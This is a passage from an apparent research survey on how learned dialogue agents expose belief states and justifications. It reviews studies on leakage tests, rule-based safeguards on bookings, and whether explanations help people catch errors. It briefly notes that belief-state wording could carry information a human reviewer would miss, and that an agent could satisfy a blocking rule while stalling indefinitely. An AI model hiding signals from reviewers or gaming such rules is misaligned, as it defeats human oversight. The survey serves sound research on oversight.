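Some dialogue systems partly address this by shortening the policy's input. *Building Markovian Generative Architectures over Pretrained LM Backbones* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) replaces the full conversation with the previous belief state, the agent's last reply and the user's latest sentence. *DORA* similarly uses its belief state, a list of active topics and the latest sentence. The policy can still react to wording that the beliefs don't record, such as an "oh well" in the user's latest sentence, but a person can read the whole input in a few seconds.

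In Liu and colleagues' experiments on MultiWOZ 2.1, the change did little harm to performance. With one language model, the success rate was 75.17%, compared with 75.97% for a system that read the full history, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 10% of the training data, a shortened history raised success from 35.7% to 49.6%, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to learn from.

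In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), a language model starts each step by updating a written belief state from the previous one, its last action and the response. It then chooses the next action from only the task instructions and the new belief state, so the whole-input condition holds by design. In theory, this restriction need not make the agent perform worse. The paper cites a 1965 result that an exact probability distribution over the hidden state contains all the information an agent needs to act optimally.

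Written beliefs are inexact, however. In five text-based tasks, including customer service, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models relied on their written beliefs instead of the full history. The models left things out of their beliefs, drew wrong conclusions or recorded events that had not happened, then carried these errors forward without the full history to check them against.

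Training reduced the performance lost by replacing the full history with beliefs. On a programming task in which a smaller model had to question a simulated user, its code passed 51.9% of the tests with the full history and 45.5% with only the beliefs. When Lidayan and colleagues also rewarded good belief states, the second figure rose to 47.9%. In a code-guessing game, this method eliminated the gap. On the programming task, a belief state earned a higher reward if it helped the model to reconstruct the user's last message. This favours information the model can recover from the text, which a person may not be able to recover. The belief states looked interpretable on inspection, but their wording could still carry information that a person would miss. A tester could check for this by paraphrasing the belief state and seeing whether the action changes.

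Dokme and Heck compared several ways to correct the database queries of five language models. In two of them, a program built each query from a complete written state:

| Method | Successful conversations | Correct queries left correct | Wrong queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no written state | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Same model writes the full state first, with ten examples | 36.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
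| A separately trained tracker writes the full state | 37.2% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Selective corrections, no written state | 37.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |

Writing the state improved success, so a method can make beliefs readable and also improve performance. But it also made between a third and a half of the previously correct queries wrong. The selective method estimates from the model's activations which slots are active, takes missing values from the user's words, and leaves the rest of the query unchanged. It achieved the same success as the trained tracker and made far fewer correct queries wrong, but it produces no belief state for a person to read.

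Designers can also keep small differences between probabilities from carrying hidden information by training the tracker and the policy separately and converting every belief to a definite yes or no. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leaks by construction. But the policy then loses useful uncertainty, and it can't respond to anything the designer forgot to represent as a belief. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some concept models add a direct path from the input to the answer, and that removing it can greatly reduce their accuracy. *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (2016) takes the opposite approach and lets a network learn its own summary of the conversation, which it presents as an advantage because developers don't have to design one.

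A leak test has to cover both what the beliefs contain and how the agent might bypass them. Parisini and colleagues measure how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than the true concept does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four kinds of model. One got a nearly perfect score of 0.0017 because it predicted the answer directly from the image, so its concepts didn't need to contain extra information. A dialogue agent that ignored its beliefs and read the transcript could score equally well. The test with two conversations would expose that agent, but it might miss a signal inside the beliefs, since two belief states that differ by 0.03 don't count as the same. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also found that the stability of its leakage measure varied with the classifier used to estimate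 it.

To link replies to beliefs, *AuGPT* replaces some belief states or replies with mismatched ones during training and teaches the model to detect the mismatch. This may make contradictions rarer, but a reply can match the beliefs without depending on them.

Restricting the policy requires the least knowledge of how it works. Suppose a program blocks every booking unless *confirmed(day)* is in the belief base. With twenty yes-or-no beliefs, this prevents a booking in all 524,288 states where the day is unconfirmed, regardless of what the policy has learned or what else it reads. The designer doesn't need to test any of those states. But the rule depends on the entry being true, so if the tracker records "Thursday?" as a confirmation, the wrong booking will go through. The rule also leaves the policy free to choose any act it doesn't forbid, so an agent could obey it while repeatedly asking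 "Which day would you like?" and never booking a table.

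## Do beliefs and justifications help people judge an agent correctly?

A belief state or a justification helps only if a person reads it and draws the right conclusion, whereas a rule that blocks unconfirmed bookings works even if nobody reads it. A restaurant manager might read that the agent believed the day was Tuesday and still not notice that the guest had asked for Thursday.

### Liking, trusting, predicting and noticing errors

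Researchers often test explanations by asking people what they think of them. High ratings can mean several things, so it helps to separate four outcomes:

| Outcome | What a researcher could ask a guest |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | "How useful was this reason?" |
| Trusting the agent | "Would you let it book for you again?" |
| Predicting its next act | "What will it do if you ask for a table for eight?" |
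| Noticing its errors | "Is this the booking you asked for?" |

Whether people notice errors is the most direct measure of how well they can scrutinize an agent, because they examine its beliefs mainly to find out whether its reply was right. Predicting the agent's behavior also matters, since it shows that a person understands how the agent tends to behave. But a guest may correctly predict that the agent will book without confirming and still not notice that it has the wrong day. Trust is useful only if people trust the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong. Liking an explanation may help scrutiny, but only by making people more willing to read it.

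In the rescue simulation described earlier, people predicted the agent's actions better with tree-based explanations, but didn't prefer them or reliably spot false statements in them. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which studies the clarifying questions that language models ask, cites research with a similar result. People accepted wrong recommendations less often when measures made them deliberate, but they rated those measures less favourably.

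### When people want an explanation from a robot

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked when people want an explanation and what it should contain. They studied a kitchen-cleaning robot rather than an agent that books tables. In their main example, a user tells the robot to put the dirty cups in the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, although the table with the cups is nearer.

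The participants were 33 volunteers from several academic institutions, 70% of them aged 25 to 34. They saw a picture of the kitchen and read three to six scenarios, each with an action they would probably not expect. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations were.

Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.6. Assuming the model used the raw surprise ratings, about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 89% of those who gave the middle rating. The 120 responses came from only 33 people, so the interval is probably too narrow.

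The participants also had clear preferences about content:

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key conditions and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only the specific action | 1.53 |

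Participants evidently wanted the few beliefs that mattered, such as that the dishwasher was closed, more than the whole belief state.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms, one of which decides when to explain. For each action a, it keeps a set N(a) of the actions the user expects to follow. When the robot adopts a plan, the algorithm checks every pair of consecutive actions. If the later action is not in the earlier action's set, the algorithm triggers an explanation and adds the later action to that set, so it won't explain the same sequence again. The sets can start empty, or a developer can fill them with common sequences. Each user can have separate sets.

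The other algorithm composes the explanation. It collects the context conditions of the current plan and the plans above it, then searches the remaining steps for the first one that changes any of those conditions. The explanation consists of those conditions and the steps up to that point. In the kitchen, the robot would report that the dishwasher was closed and that it was going there to open it. Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason but did not test the algorithms with people or on a physical robot.

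A restaurant agent that used the same test for surprise would not explain the wrong Tuesday booking. A user who has named a day expects a booking next, so *book* would be in the expected set whichever day the agent had stored. The developer could extend the set to include the day, but the agent would then have to know which day the user expected, which is what it got wrong. Users can ask for an explanation themselves when something surprises them, but they would not notice the wrong day if the agent only wrote "Your table is booked."

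### Beliefs, goals and preferences as reasons

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked 74 people about a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys a bus ticket home for a user who normally walks or cycles. Participants rated and ranked five explanations made from beliefs, desires, "valuings" and links. A valuing is a reason for preferring one option to the others, such as the bus being fastest. A link connects one action to a later one that it makes possible.

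The favourite explanation combined beliefs with a valuing: no bicycle was available, there was money for the bus, and the bus was fastest. The two explanations without a valuing, one giving only beliefs and the other giving beliefs and a desire, came last. In a statistical model of the rankings, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Including a link reduced the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation had one, so people may have objected to its length instead.

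Beliefs did much better in the kitchen study. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues didn't offer valuings and the closed dishwasher was enough to explain what the robot did. Having money for the bus, by contrast, makes a bus journey possible but doesn't explain why it is better than walking. A learned booking policy is often similar, because the agent's beliefs allow several acts and trained scores select one. A belief base therefore can't supply the reason people valued most by itself.

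In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which answer "why did you do this instead of that?" and leave out anything that doesn't distinguish the two. When an agent fetches coffee and takes its own staff card, the full explanation contains six reasons. The contrastive explanation for not borrowing a colleague's card contains two, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

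Winikoff analysed responses from 104 adults, who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident than people given none that the system had acted correctly.

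The full explanations seem to have lowered confidence unnecessarily, since Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy. Lower confidence would be a good result if the system had made a mistake. Participants rated their own understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one scenario, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about 26% of the time. The survey did not ask participants to predict an action or find an error.

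People's preferences were also mixed. They favoured contrastive explanations in two scenarios, full explanations in two others, and neither significantly in the rest. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation may disappoint people if it rules out an alternative they never considered. A guest who asks "Why Tuesday?" with Thursday in mind would learn little from hearing why the agent didn't choose Wednesday. The agent can avoid this by asking which alternative the guest means.

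### Explanations of wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations affect people's acceptance of wrong answers. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The participants then gave their own answers, which agreed with Theta's this often:

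| What accompanied the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without explanations, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Explanations increased this agreement, lowering the share of wrong answers that participants rejected from 21.8% to 17.2%. Sources alone raised that share to 31.8%.

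Explanations still improved participants' overall accuracy, from 44.5% to 47.7% when averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, because they raised agreement with the right answers more than agreement with the wrong ones. An agent's explanations can therefore help users on average while also leading them to accept more of its errors. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants were likely to ask one without an explanation, but only 27.6% with one.

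Contradictions helped people to catch errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, for example by claiming that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then giving population figures that imply about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. (Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier in some other way.)

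Theta's explanations gave reasons for believing an answer but didn't describe how a model had reached it. A justification taken from a belief base has different content, and its effect probably depends on what the reader already knows. If the agent says "I booked Tuesday because I believed you wanted Tuesday", the guest knows for certain that the belief is wrong. "I booked Tuesday because Thursday was full" is more like Theta's explanations because it sounds reasonable and the guest can't check it. Showing the database result would give the guest a source, but people often ignore sources. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

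An agent can also make people too suspicious. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong answers and underreliance as rejecting right ones, and notes that underreliance can be just as harmful. A guest who no longer believes the agent might phone the restaurant to check every booking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to try to reduce underreliance without increasing overreliance as much.

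### The effort of reading beliefs at every turn

Showing the belief state at all times avoids having to guess when a user wants an explanation. In *Convey*, Jain, Kota and colleagues gave a shoe-shopping chatbot a window that shows the details it is currently using. Details taken from the user's words are in black, the chatbot's own assumptions are in grey, and users can click on either to change it. In a test with 16 people, most of them engineers, participants preferred the chatbot with the window. It also did better on mental demand and effort, according to *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019).

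The window therefore seems not to have burdened participants, at least with a few details and a short task, but it didn't clearly save them time. They sent an average of 6.3 messages with it and 9.8 without it, but they also used the window 7.8 times. The task took 8.3 minutes with the window and 7.6 without, not a significant difference. The logs recorded time, messages and the number of shoes viewed, but not how many wrong details people noticed. In a study of *ChatrEx*, a chatbot interface for spreadsheets that shows what caused a breakdown, 14 people likewise judged its usefulness, transparency and trustworthiness.

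No published study appears to test whether people catch more errors when they can see a learned dialogue agent's belief base. Dey and colleagues' confirmation turns come close to testing this, but a language model played the user. In a direct test, researchers would plant wrong beliefs in some bookings and show participants the reply alone, the reply with the beliefs, or the reply with a justification. They would count both the wrong bookings people caught and the right ones they challenged. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong bookings caught, with 80% power, would require about 95 people per group if each person saw one wrong booking.

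Such a test would also have to last long enough for people to get bored. Suppose that one booking in 50 is wrong and that checking the beliefs once takes ten seconds. Users would spend about eight minutes between them for each error they caught, even if they never missed one. That is worthwhile if it saves four people a wasted evening, but each user would see dozens of correct belief states before a wrong one and might stop looking. Checking at all seven turns of a conversation would take almost an hour per error. It would be quicker to show only the beliefs that the booking depends on, once, just before the agent makes the booking.

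### Users, developers and auditors

How much of the record a person should read depends on what they want to find out.

| Reader | Main question | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| User | Did the agent understand me? | The few beliefs about the request, in ordinary words, before the booking |
| Developer | Which part of the program caused this fault? | The full log of the turn, and a copy of the policy to rerun |
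| Auditor | How often does this happen, and to whom? | Records of many conversations, the actual outcomes and the policy version |

Users know best what they wanted, so they can notice that an agent has recorded the wrong day without understanding the program. They have little basis for judging whether its stated reasons are faithful. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives the example of a man who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant cites his earlier remarks about travelling with a child and enjoying the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant found them afterwards to support it.

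Accurate information can also be useless to the person who receives it. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app what worried it. The app replies with fatigue scores, blood pressure averages and a medication adherence score. She reads them twice without understanding and doesn't mention them to her doctor. Mathur and Desai conclude that an agent should adapt its explanations over several turns and invite questions. Theirs is a position paper whose scenarios draw on earlier research, and it doesn't measure whether this would help anyone notice a mistake.

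The same list of scores might be what a developer needs. Developers can also use information that would mean nothing to a guest, such as the 0.39 probability the agent had assigned to Thursday. The hospital staff who evaluated the MAIDS chatbot were domain experts, and they could tell that its rules were incomplete because they knew how a hospital assigns beds.

An auditor can't rely on the agent's own justifications, since their accuracy is one of the things under review. Reading conversations one at a time may not be enough either. Suppose the agent books the wrong day for 2% of guests overall but for 8% of those with a particular accent. In each wrong booking, the belief state would look like an ordinary mishearing, and the justification might be faithful. The auditor would find the pattern only by comparing error rates between groups of guests.
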